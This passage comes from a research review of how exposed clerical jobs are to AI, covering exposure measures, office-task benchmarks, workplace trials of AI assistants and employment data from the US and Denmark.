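Data entry keyers rank near the top on Anthropic's measure, but *Artificial Intelligence & Labor* (2026), a research post that also uses Anthropic's data, lists them, along with payroll clerks and legal secretaries, among the occupations that use AI far less than their exposure would predict. The post measures each occupation's share of all Claude use, over 13% of which comes from programmers and software developers alone, whereas Anthropic counts tasks that Claude does enough of to pass a threshold and weights them by how much of the working day they fill. Data entry has one dominant task, so it scores high if that task passes the threshold, even if data entry makes up a small part of Claude's total use.

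Brookings describes the same gap across several clerical occupations, which rank low on current use of AI but high on potential exposure. The post attributes the gap to how offices organise their work, not to any difficulty AI has with the tasks. A programmer can paste code into a chatbot, but a payroll clerk's employer has to connect AI to the payroll system before she can use it on her data.

Privacy may be another reason some workers use AI less than their exposure scores predict. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of workers about the tasks they use AI for. Some exposure scores explained about half of the variation in use between occupations and tasks, according to Equitable Growth's summary of the study. But only 16.8% of medical secretaries used AI, compared with the 61% predicted by their exposure.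 Workers in jobs built around sensitive records generally used it much less than predicted.

Low use of AI in an occupation can mean that AI can't do the work or that employers haven't installed it yet. The second explanation seems more likely for medical secretaries, since much of their work resembles that of other secretaries. If hospitals approve AI tools for patient records, use could rise quickly without any change in the tasks.

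Surveys that ask workers about their use of AI also miss some of the most important automation. If a clinic installs an AI phone system and doesn't hire a new receptionist when the current one leaves, it no longer has a receptionist to survey.

A different weakness of conversation data is that they don't show who is asking. A shop owner who uses Claude to write a payment reminder may add to the measured exposure of billing clerks, even if she never employed one. Such use can threaten clerical jobs, but counting it can also exaggerate how much workers in an occupation use AI. In one dataset, more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were matched to the task "Edit written materials or documents", although only 1.6% of workers are in occupations that list it. Across tasks, the correlation between the survey by Bick and colleagues and measures based on chats was below 0.4, where 1 would be perfect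 agreement.

### Adjusting for who uses AI

Computer and mathematical occupations have 3.4% of American jobs but account for 32% of conversations in the consumer version of Claude. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, argue that measures built on such data mix up two things: how well AI suits an occupation's tasks, and how common that occupation is among the platform's users. They corrected for this with a simple formula:

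Adjusted score = original score × (share of employment ÷ share of conversations)

Yin and Ogut adjusted a version of Anthropic's measure that weights Eloundou's ratings by each occupation's share of conversations. They multiplied each occupation's score by the ratio of its share of jobs to its share of conversations, so an occupation with 2% of jobs but 1% of conversations would have its score doubled. Before the adjustment, the most exposed occupations included statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries. Afterwards, they were customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers. Customer service representatives rose 145 places and office clerks 132, while statistical assistants fell 340.

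Yin told The New York Times, in an article republished by The Star as *Forget coders. The real AI threat is in the back office*, that "the most affected jobs are secretaries, are routine clerks". Her paper supports this better for clerks than for secretaries, which it doesn't list among the top occupations. The adjustment raises the exposure of a few very large clerical occupations but lowers that of office and administrative work as a group, because clerical tasks too are overrepresented in conversations with Claude.

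Part of the rise comes from weighting by employment instead of conversations, which gives an occupation a higher score for having more workers. There are about twenty times as many general office clerks as data entry keyers, so the office clerks would score far higher even if AI suited both jobs equally well.

The adjusted ranking therefore shows which occupations have the largest numbers of exposed workers, which is useful for dividing a retraining budget but not for judging how exposed any one clerk's job is. Yin and Ogut imagined a $10 billion fund divided among occupations by exposure. With weights based on Claude conversations, $3.87 billion went to occupations with above-median pay in which more than 60% of workers had a bachelor's degree. Weighting by employment instead moved that money towards middle-wage occupations.

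Rankings from usage data also change quickly. Between Anthropic's first data release, in December 2024, and its fifth, in February 2026, 42% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the ranking. Yin and Ogut attribute this mainly to changes in who used Claude, partly because Anthropic launched a tool for programmers during that time. But the models also improved over those fourteen months, so some of the movement may reflect new abilities.

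Massenkoff and McCrory checked whether their measure is useful by comparing it with the BLS's ten-year projections of occupational growth. For each 10 percentage points of observed exposure, projected growth was 0.6 points lower. They found no such relationship for Eloundou's ratings alone. Because the projections are forecasts, this shows that two sets of analysts broadly agree, not that exposed jobs will disappear. Yin and Ogut found that their adjustment removed 45% of the association. When they used workers' own reports of AI use, occupations that used more AI had higher projected growth. These differing results make it hard to treat any single exposure score as a measure of risk.

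### Clerical work in the global index

Clerical work also ranks highest in the AI exposure index in *Generative AI and jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025), which the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, published with Poland's National Research Institute in May 2025. The study used Polish labour data, surveys of workers and expert reviews (Párraga Pérez, 2025). It sorted exposed occupations into four levels according to how far AI could automate their tasks.

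Asking workers about their tasks avoids one weakness of Eloundou's ratings, but evidence from Poland may not reflect office work in some other countries. A clerk who keeps paper ledgers in a town with unreliable electricity has the same job title as a clerk in Warsaw whose files are all digital.

About a quarter of workers worldwide are in occupations with some exposure to generative AI, and 3.3% are in the most exposed category. Exposure rises with national income, from 11% of employment in low-income countries to 34% in wealthy ones, according to Aix-Marseille University's *Generative AI and Jobs*. Much of this difference arises because richer countries employ a larger share of their workers in offices.

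Women are more exposed than men, largely because more of them do clerical work. A country's overall exposure can therefore hide a large difference between the sexes.

The ILO expects AI to transform most exposed jobs rather than replace them, according to *One in four jobs at risk of being transformed by GenAI*, its announcement of the index. This applies to exposed jobs in general, most of which include tasks that still need a person. It is least reassuring for clerical workers, whose occupations rank highest on the index because AI could do so many of their tasks.

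### How the clerical occupations compare

In February 2026 the Budget Lab at Yale University compared seven measures of exposure. *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that all seven ranked plumbers near the bottom, but their rankings differed more for occupations near the top. Much clerical work ranks near the top, so small differences in a clerical occupation's rank mean little. None of the measures includes adaptive capacity, or how well workers could cope with losing their jobs.

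The evidence of high exposure is most consistent for customer service representatives. It is also strong for data entry keyers, whose main task people already automate with Claude. Human raters scored the exposure of secretaries, receptionists and office clerks well above average, but there is less evidence that AI already does their work.

The table multiplies β by the number of jobs in 2025 to estimate roughly how much exposed work each occupation contains. General office clerks rank fourth of the five rated occupations by β alone, but second by this product. The last column gives any results from the other measures that are specific to an occupation.

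| Occupation | β, human ratings | Jobs × β (millions) | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 70% | 1.9 | "Very high" in the BLS categories; second of all occupations on Anthropic's measure; among the top after Yin and Ogut's adjustment |
| Receptionists | 58% | 0.6 | – |
| General secretaries | 57% | 1.1 | – |
| General office clerks | 50% | 1.3 | Among the top after Yin and Ogut's adjustment |
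| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 31% | 0.5 | – |
| Data entry keyers | – | – | 67% on Anthropic's measure, but a smaller share of Claude use than exposure predicts |
| Payroll clerks and legal secretaries | – | – | Smaller share of Claude use than exposure predicts |
| Medical secretaries | – | – | 16.8% use AI, against 61% predicted from exposure |

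## Tests of AI on office tasks

Exposure scores depend on someone's judgement of what AI could do with a task, while tests have AI do the task. Some tests have a model work alone, which gives evidence about automation, and others have people use AI in their normal jobs, which gives evidence about augmentation. Models working alone have improved very quickly, and by 2026 experts usually rated their work at least as highly as a professional's. Trials with office workers have found smaller benefits, typically a saving of less than half an hour a day, but most of these trials used older models.

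### AI working alone

OpenAI's GDPval is a test of work that people in 44 occupations do at a computer. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe how it works:

1. Someone with at least four years' experience in the occupation (14 on average) writes a request based on a real piece of work, attaches the files it needs and produces an answer.
2. At least three reviewers check that the task is realistic and that another member of the occupation could do it.
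3. A model gets the same request and files, and has one attempt.
4. Other members of the occupation compare the two answers without being told which is which.

The score is the share of comparisons in which the model's answer wins or ties. In one sample task on the *GDPval* conference poster, a concierge at a golf club in Hawaii has to turn a list of steps and some screenshots into a polished guide to taking reservations. The human answers to the 220 tasks that experts graded took an average of 404 minutes each.

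In the first results, from September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score, at 47.6%. GPT-4o, released in spring 2024, scored 12.4%. By December 2025 the top scores had passed 70%, and *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) discusses a result of 70.9%. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Models have improved further since then, but the newest comparisons include only models' answers, not people's. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranks models with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, leads with 1866 points, and Claude Opus 5, released two months earlier, has 1730. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means judges would prefer the newer model's work about 69% of the time.

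GDPval covers the occupations whose workers earn the most in total in each industry. It therefore includes medical secretaries, customer service representatives, order clerks, shipping clerks and supervisors of office staff, but not general secretaries, receptionists or bookkeeping clerks. In early results, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 76% of comparisons with shipping, receiving and inventory clerks and 81% with counter and rental clerks, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks*. But each occupation has only five graded tasks, so a single task can move a score by 20 points.

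The grading is noisy too. Two experts judging the same work agreed only 71% of the time. Some graders could probably guess which answer came from a model, because OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. OpenAI also has an interest in the results, although a competitor's model came first in the original ranking.

A more serious limit for clerical work is that GDPval excludes physical work and tasks that require personal data, a company's own software, communication between people or extensive unwritten knowledge. Of the eight items in the invented school secretary's day, only typing up the meeting notes and checking the teacher's letter would clearly qualify.

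### Harder tests and simulated offices

*JobBench*, a 2026 test, includes more clerical occupations and is much harder. It uses tasks that workers want to hand over to AI, and gives the models sets of documents with hidden problems. In a task for a reporter, for example, a table of lead tests has no data for three years because the state never submitted any. A model's score is the share of points it earns on a weighted checklist.

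| Occupation | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 20 | 46 | 72 |
| Data entry keyers | 20 | 55 | 59 |
| Medical secretaries | 8 | 41 | 51 |
| Customer service representatives | 8 | 29 | 21 |
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 14 | 51 | 19 |
| All occupations in the test | 21.9 | 36.7 | 38.9 |

Claude Opus 4 dates from 2025, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 from early 2026, so the newest models would probably do better. Scores for single occupations vary too much to rank the models. GPT-5.4 beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 26 points on secretaries' tasks but lost by 32 on bookkeepers' tasks.

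GPT-5.4 earned only 38.9% of the points on JobBench but won or tied 83% of its comparisons on GDPval. Scoring explains part of the gap, because a model can beat a professional's answer and still miss many checklist items that the professional might have missed too. The rest is probably due to JobBench's hidden problems, since GDPval's requests mostly spell out what the worker needs to know.

Unlike the previous two tests, *TheAgentCompany* (2024) requires a model to ask colleagues for help. It simulates a small software company that, according to *TheMCPCompany* (2025), has working software for chat, shared files and project management, with language models playing the other employees. The test has 175 tasks, including administrative work and financial analysis, and a model earns partial credit for completing some of a task's steps. *TheAgentCompany* concluded that the AI systems of the time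 were "not close to automating every task", even though the tasks were well defined.

Later models do far better in some simulations. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on Tau2-bench Telecom, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5*. In that test, a model gives technical support to a simulated customer, and both must take steps to fix the fault. The same model scored 78.7% on OSWorld-Verified, which tests whether AI can operate ordinary computer programs. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI announced a new record for using computers and browsers.

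These results matter for receptionists and customer service representatives because they cover conversations and software that GDPval leaves out. But a simulated customer with a faulty phone is easier to deal with than many real callers, who may be upset or unable to describe the problem.

### Support agents who use AI

The best-known study of AI in a clerical job is *Generative AI at Work*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. It followed 5,179 customer support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant. The study first appeared in 2023, so the assistant was primitive by today's standards. The agents resolved more problems per hour, and fewer of them quit. As the review *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) summarises, the gains went mainly to newer and less skilled agents, while the most skilled and experienced hardly benefited.

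One explanation is that the assistant passed on the best agents' habits to everyone else. New agents could then give answers that would otherwise have taken them months to learn, while experts already knew what it suggested.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, where customers make about 400,000 requests a day for online help with their orders. Some agents got an AI assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and wrote a proposed solution, which the agents could send, edit or ignore.

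Customer service agents with the AI assistant finished chats faster and got higher ratings from customers, but just as many customers came back within three days with the same problem. The assistant seems to have made the conversations more pleasant without improving the solutions, so a company that looked only at ratings would overestimate the benefit.

At Taobao, the weakest agents again gained most, but among the fifth with the highest ratings before the trial, ratings fell and more customers had to come back. Taobao's agents handle several chats at once. When the top agents used the assistant, they spent longer away from each chat and took longer to reply, so Ni and colleagues suspect that it disrupted a routine that had worked well.

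Because chats got shorter and repeat contacts did not rise, fewer agents could handle the same number of customers. A tool that helps novices most also makes the job easier to enter, which lowers pay in Autor and Thompson's model. Support agents could therefore lose jobs or pay, even though the assistant made most of them better at their work.

The human agents in the trial also handled only the cases that an older form of automation, Taobao's chatbot, had failed to solve. Alibaba built the agents' assistant in 2023, and a newer model might solve more of these cases without a human agent.

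### Office assistants

Trials of general AI office assistants have mostly tested Microsoft's Copilot, which works inside email, word processing and meeting software. In an early laboratory experiment, Microsoft (2024) timed 147 freelancers on four office tasks. Those with Copilot wrote documents 63% faster and summarised a meeting 19% faster. They believed Copilot had saved them 36 minutes, but the measured saving was 12, so the experiment is useful mainly as a warning that surveys can overstate time savings.

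The largest randomised trial gave Copilot to half of 7,137 office workers for six months. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reported that workers who used it in more than half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email. A 2026 revision put the saving at about two hours for users, according to Collab365's *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*. Much of the difference seems to arise because the revision counts the 80% who used the tool at all. The average saving across everyone offered Copilot was 1.3 hours in the first version and 1.4 in the revision.

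| Trial | Source of the figures | Email | Documents | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft laboratory experiment | Timed tasks | – | 63% faster | Summaries 19% faster |
| Dillon and colleagues, with 2026 revision | Randomised trial | 1.4 hours a week less, for everyone offered the tool | Moderately faster | No significant change in time spent |
| British government evaluation | Users' reports | – | 1.3 hours saved per drafting task | 0.7 hours saved per set of notes |

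The last row comes from TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK*. The evaluation found no evidence that Copilot made staff more productive overall, although 80% of them found it useful. Users reported that scheduling, a central part of a secretary's job, took about 35 minutes longer with Copilot.

Another British trial was more positive. The Government Digital Service's *M365 Copilot Experiment Findings Report* (2025) reported that civil servants saved an average of 26 minutes a day, with similar results across grades and professions. The service combined usage records with a survey and focus groups, so the minutes are probably users' own estimates. If they overestimated as much as Microsoft's freelancers did, the true saving was about nine minutes a day. The randomised trial suggests a saving between the two, of about 17 minutes a day (1.4 hours a week).

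At that rate, an employer would need about 29 workers to free up one 40-hour week, and the time would come in small pieces spread across their days. Dillon and colleagues found that workers given Copilot spent less time working outside regular hours, but found no clear change in the number or kind of tasks they did. Some of the benefit therefore went to the workers as free time, which doesn't allow an employer to cut a post.

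Copilot mainly changed tasks that people can do alone, such as answering email, which they can now do faster. Shortening a meeting requires everyone in it to agree. Dillon and colleagues studied the first year after the tool's release, when few offices had reorganised their work around it.

These trials covered office workers in general, so they provide little direct evidence about secretaries. Managers who save time with Copilot may also use it for work they used to give their secretaries, much as managers began typing their own letters once they had personal computers. A trial that measures only managers' time would not show how this affects secretaries.

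### Why doing the tasks is not the same as replacing the worker

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) reported that models did GDPval tasks about 100 times faster and cheaper than experts. That comparison leaves out the time people spend checking the work and fixing it. Patwardhan and colleagues use a simple formula for a worker who tries the model once and redoes the task herself if the result isn't good enough:

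Expected time = model's time + checking time + (1 − success rate) × time to do the task by hand

On average, a person took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to check a model's attempt at it. GPT-5 took four or five minutes and succeeded 39% of the time, so the expected total, including checking its work and redoing failed tasks, was about 360 minutes. Although GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as a person, using it saved the person only about 11% of her time. GPT-4o succeeded 12.5% of the time, so she would have finished sooner without it.

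If GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% counts as its success rate and nothing else changes, the total falls to about 175 minutes, a saving of 57%. That is large enough to affect staffing. But 109 of those minutes are spent checking, and even a perfect model would not reduce them unless people checked faster or checked less.

Firms can reduce checking by sorting work according to risk. Open Magazine reports that OpenAI's communications team, for example, lets an AI agent handle low-risk requests for speakers with no human involved. A school could let AI confirm routine appointments but have the secretary read every letter about a child's behaviour. How much checking an office can safely drop depends on how much harm the model's mistakes could do.

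When experts on GDPval preferred the human answer, the most common reason was that the model had not fully followed its instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 often failed to produce a promised document or to use the data they had been given. GPT-5 lost mostly because of formatting, and stray black squares appeared in more than half of its PDFs. A longer prompt telling GPT-5 to check its pages as images eliminated the squares and raised its win rate by 5 percentage points.

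A second group of experts reviewed the GPT-5 answers that had lost to a human's. They rated about 29% of them unfit for use, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic, such as insulting a customer or recommending fraud. If the same share of GPT-5.5's losing answers were catastrophic, that would be about one in 220 of all its answers. An office that sent out a thousand unchecked documents a month would then send four or five catastrophic ones. The experts did not rate the human answers in this way, so the figures can't show whether a clerk would do better.

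Missing context is another reason an AI that scores well on a test may not do as well in an office. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GDPval's requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where in the files to find a figure. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing details. A head teacher who asks a secretary to move Thursday's meeting doesn't say which teachers are avoiding each other, but the secretary knows or knows whom to ask.

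Better software access solves part of this problem. A 2026 model that can search the school's email and calendars can find much of the context itself, which GPT-5 could not do in that experiment. It still can't find information that nobody has written down. The low JobBench scores also suggest that models from early 2026 often missed problems in documents they did have.

Errors also multiply when one task depends on another. Suppose that arranging a school trip takes eight steps, from checking the calendar to collecting payment, and AI gets each one right 95% of the time. If mistakes are independent and nobody catches them, the whole job goes right only 66% of the time. At 99% per step, it goes right 92% of the time. Small improvements in reliability can therefore greatly increase how much of a process an office can hand over, and automation may arrive suddenly after years in which AI seemed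 almost good enough. GPT-5.5's 98% in simulated telephone support suggests that AI is already almost reliable enough to take over some standard processes.

Better models would make much less difference to work that requires physical presence or trust. A language model can't open the post or sit at the front desk. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* notes that GDPval also leaves out what happens between tasks, such as building trust with clients over time. An angry parent may want to talk to a person who can be held responsible for the answer. Some of this protection from automation could fade, since many customers already accept a chatbot for refunds.

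An employer can need fewer people even if some of these obstacles remain, because a smaller staff can share the tasks that AI can't do. Transformer points out that new employees learn a job by doing routine tasks, and that companies may stop hiring beginners if AI can do those tasks.

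## What employment records show since 2022

Several large clerical occupations have been losing jobs since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but total American clerical employment has hardly changed. The clearest sign of trouble is that employers have been hiring people in their early twenties less often for jobs that AI could do. Economists disagree about whether AI is the reason.

Very little of this research is specifically about clerical workers. Beth Livingston of the University of Iowa reviewed hundreds of papers on technology and office work and rarely found more than a handful a year on AI and clerical jobs, according to the Tippie College of Business' *Few studies have examined the impact of AI* (2026). Most of the evidence covers occupations exposed to AI in general, including software developers as well as office clerks.

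### Job counts and unemployment

In November 2024 the BLS listed 18 occupations in which it saw reason to expect an effect from AI. Together they had about 10 million jobs. The table shows what happened to them between May 2024 and May 2025, according to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*.

| Occupation or group | Change in jobs | Change (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | −130,180 | −4.8 |
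| Secretaries, except legal, medical and executive | −31,030 | −1.8 |
| Sales representatives for non-technical wholesale and manufactured goods | −28,670 | −2.3 |
| All 18 listed occupations | – | −0.2 |
| The same group without medical secretaries | – | −1.6 |
| All occupations in the economy | – | +0.8 |

Medical secretaries offset most of the group's job losses. The other 17 occupations lost around 150,000 jobs, but all 18 together lost only about 20,000, so medical secretaries must have gained well over 100,000, almost as many as customer service lost. However, growing demand for healthcare created these jobs, and some may be existing jobs with a new title.

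Employment of general secretaries fell by 1.8%, slower than the average decline of about 2.5% a year in secretarial employment over the two decades after 2004, so the fall is no evidence that AI has sped up the decline. Customer service lost jobs much faster, and it also has the most consistent evidence of high exposure to AI of any clerical occupation. But the figures would look the same if companies had moved their call centres abroad.

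Employment of credit authorisers, checkers and clerks has fallen 26.2% since May 2022, the last count before ChatGPT. This was the steepest fall among the 18 occupations, followed by 20.8% for broadcast announcers and disc jockeys. Lenders were using software to score applicants long before chatbots existed, so older technology may explain much of the fall in credit clerks. The BLS combines three years of employer surveys to make these counts, so a sudden change takes time to show up.

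The household survey shows no decline in clerical work as a whole. It put the number of people in office and administrative support at 16.56 million in March 2026, up from 16.53 million a year earlier (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Table A-13. Employed and unemployed people by occupation, not seasonally adjusted*, 2026). Total employment fell by about 650,000 over the same year. The clerical increase of 36,000 could easily be noise because the survey's sample is small.

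Clerical workers are not unusually likely to be unemployed either. Their unemployment rate was 3.9% in May 2026, according to *Unemployment Rate* (2026) from FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data service. In March it was 3.8%, compared with 4.3% for all workers.

Unemployment rates are a poor way to detect automation in one occupation, because they classify unemployed people by their last job. A receptionist who loses her job and finds work in a shop is no longer unemployed, and one who gives up looking is no longer counted. School leavers who can't get a first clerical job have no previous occupation and count only in the national total, so employers could stop recruiting them without raising the clerical unemployment rate.

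Hiring has been weak across the economy. American employers added 165,000 jobs in October 2026 but averaged only 48,000 a month over the previous twelve months, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). In November they cut 6,000 jobs, while economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The BLS regards a monthly change as statistically significant only above about 122,000, so November's loss cannot be distinguished from no change.

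US unemployment fell to 4.0% in November even though the economy lost jobs, because the labour force shrank by 178,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). One economist Rainey quotes reads the low rate as a sign that nearly everyone who wants a job has one. But a low rate is little help to a clerk who has just lost her job, because she needs an employer who is hiring.

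### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI may have reduced hiring comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, which runs payrolls for more than 26 million American workers.

The study followed firms that appeared in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Together these firms had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. The study sorted the employees' occupations into five groups by β, the exposure score that gives half weight to tasks needing extra software.

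Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown like the rest (89 instead of 110 for every 100 young workers at the start). In July 2025 the shortfall was 15%.

Older workers had no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% even in the two most exposed groups. Workers under 26 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so their losses had little effect on the total. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%, compared with 6% overall.

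The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers also left their jobs less often than before, and departures fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as elsewhere. This pattern is consistent with employers reducing clerical staff by not replacing people who leave.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on conversations with Claude to separate automation from augmentation, in which AI helps people do their work. Young workers' employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation by which an occupation's AI use leaned towards automation. They found no such link with augmentation. Among workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster where people used AI mostly for augmentation. Base pay changed little in either case, though the records leave out bonuses and overtime.

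Customer service fits the general pattern, with employment falling among young workers but holding steady or growing among older ones, according to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. The pattern also extends to other clerical work. Among jobs that people can't easily do from home, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment grew more slowly in the highly exposed jobs, which include those of tellers, receptionists, office clerks and bookkeeping clerks, than in the less exposed ones.

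Experience may protect clerical workers less than it protects professionals. Among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, the most exposed ones lost jobs while the least exposed gained them. This gap appeared among workers up to age 30.

### Interest rates, earlier trends and recessions

The first version of the study appeared in August 2025, and critics soon offered other explanations. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates, while others pointed to remote work or overhiring by technology firms. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and higher borrowing costs can lead firms to stop hiring.

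Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations after adjusting for other differences between them.

| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Amount of remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 |
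| All three | −8.0 |

Interest rates make almost no difference in this test, but the test is weaker than it looks because its measure of sensitivity to rates comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects their effects on industries that produce goods. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked, which is stronger evidence against interest rates as the explanation. Leaving out technology firms and computer occupations also changed the results little.

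Adjusting for education matters much more, halving the gap. With all three adjustments, the estimate is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Whether to adjust for education depends on why graduates are struggling. If the pandemic disrupted their studies, the adjustment removes a source of error. But if AI is best at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach, the adjustment also removes part of AI's effect. This question matters less for clerks, since the gap also appears in occupations with few graduates.

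Employment in jobs exposed to AI was also falling relative to other jobs before ChatGPT. In mid-2020, early in the pandemic, young workers' relative employment in these jobs had risen to about 13 points above its earlier level. It has since fallen by about 30 points. Thirteen of those points reverse the early rise, and the other 17 need another explanation.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used government records to compare young workers with older ones, both in industries exposed to generative AI and in other industries. By their measure, young workers in exposed industries fell behind by about 16% between 2022 and the end of 2025. By the same measure, they fell behind by about 15% around the 2001 recession and about 18% around the 2008–09 recession, before employers had chatbots.

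There was no recession this time, though. In the earlier periods, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs, but recently their employment has held up. The recent fall is also larger than Meng and Chen usually found in periods without a downturn. So employers have been treating young applicants roughly as they would in a recession, while keeping their experienced staff. AI could explain that, but so could employers' nervousness about the economy and reluctance to lay anyone off.

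The size of the gap is also uncertain. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 13 points in ADP's records but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the margin of error for the 2-point estimate includes zero. Using the smaller monthly household survey, Meng and Chen got either 12% or 2%, depending on how they combined occupations.

ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and manufacturers. Its figures differ from the government survey mostly in education, healthcare and public administration, as Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen explain in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). Those sectors employ many secretaries, so the payroll figures may be a poor guide to hiring in schools, hospitals and government offices.

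Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Brynjolfsson told Fortune that the gap is "not going away", whatever its cause.

### Danish workplaces that adopted chatbots

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses survey data to identify which firms actually use AI, which exposure scores can't show. Statistics Denmark can send a survey to every Dane's digital mailbox and link the answers to official records of pay, hours and occupation. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed people in 11 exposed occupations, including office clerks, customer support specialists and accountants. In late 2024 they had answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces.

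One study compared workers who used chatbots with similar workers who didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release. By December 2024, the average effects on pay and hours were close to zero, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. The effects were not statistically significant in any of the 11 occupations studied, including office clerks.

Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots didn't differ from others in employment, hiring or departures. Young Danish workers lost ground in occupations exposed to AI, as young Americans did, but no more so at the workplaces that encouraged chatbots. This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the American losses. If chatbots were doing junior employees' work, the losses should have been largest where employers encouraged chatbots.

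AI could still have reduced employment in ways this comparison misses. A firm might stop hiring because it expects to use AI next year, or because it is losing customers to a rival that already does. In either case, the firm would count as a non-adopter. Firms that adopt AI early may also be growing faster for other reasons, which would hide any jobs they cut. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise several of these objections to studies that compare adopters with non-adopters.

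The Danish results are also getting old. In 2024, models rarely matched professionals on OpenAI's GDPval test, but by 2026 they usually did. Employers in the Danish study were mostly deciding how to use a tool that helped people write, whereas many now have software that can finish a document or handle a customer's request without help.

Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation, and Humlum and Vestergaard found the strongest movement into IT support and clerical work. Neither field requires a formal qualification, and a chatbot can supply some of the knowledge newcomers lack. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for users who changed occupation, whatever their new job, than for other workers. These moves are good news for people who want office jobs, but they may mean more competition and lower pay for existing clerks.

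### How much job loss could stay hidden

Several American studies have also found no clear loss of jobs in exposed occupations as a whole. Such a null result can mean that there was no effect, or that the data were too noisy to show one.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, compared null results with an extreme case in which employers turn all the time AI saves into job cuts. From late 2024 to mid-2026, American workers used generative AI for 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours and reported that it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their working hours. In the period used for the main comparison, each hour of AI use saved about 0.36 hours.

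If every hour saved by AI became a lost job, an occupation whose workers spend 10% of their time using AI would lose about 3.5% of its jobs. The household survey can't rule out that this has already happened, because even a loss of about 3.8% would be within its margin of error. A second comparison, with different dates and groups, could have missed even larger losses.

Meng and Chen's central estimate is that exposed occupations did slightly better than others, so their results are not evidence that the losses happened. They also assume that an hour of AI use has the same effect on jobs in every occupation, which is unlikely.

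One version of the calculation, which removed an earlier trend in employment, at first seemed to exclude the extreme case. That result disappeared when Meng and Chen increased the number of random resamples of the data from 499 to almost two million.

A saving of 2.2% of working hours across the whole workforce equals the work of about 3.6 million people. Employers have probably cut far fewer jobs than that. In Denmark, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and office workers with Copilot took some of their saved time as free time. Workers also tend to overestimate how much time they save. If the true savings are smaller, fewer jobs would be lost even if employers turned all the saved time into job cuts, and a survey would have even more trouble detecting the loss.

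The Danish data narrow the range. Under similar assumptions, Meng and Chen calculate that lost jobs for young workers could equal at most a little over a third of the time chatbots saved.

Employers' job counts, which are larger than the household survey, show that employment grew about 2.7 percentage points less between May 2022 and May 2025 for each standard deviation of observed exposure. It had already grown about 1.6 points less between 2016 and 2019, though that estimate is imprecise. When Meng and Chen compared occupations only within the same broad group, such as one clerical job with another, the recent difference shrank to 0.7 points and was no longer statistically significant. Some of the apparent effect of exposure may therefore come from the long decline of office work as a whole.

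### Changes inside jobs

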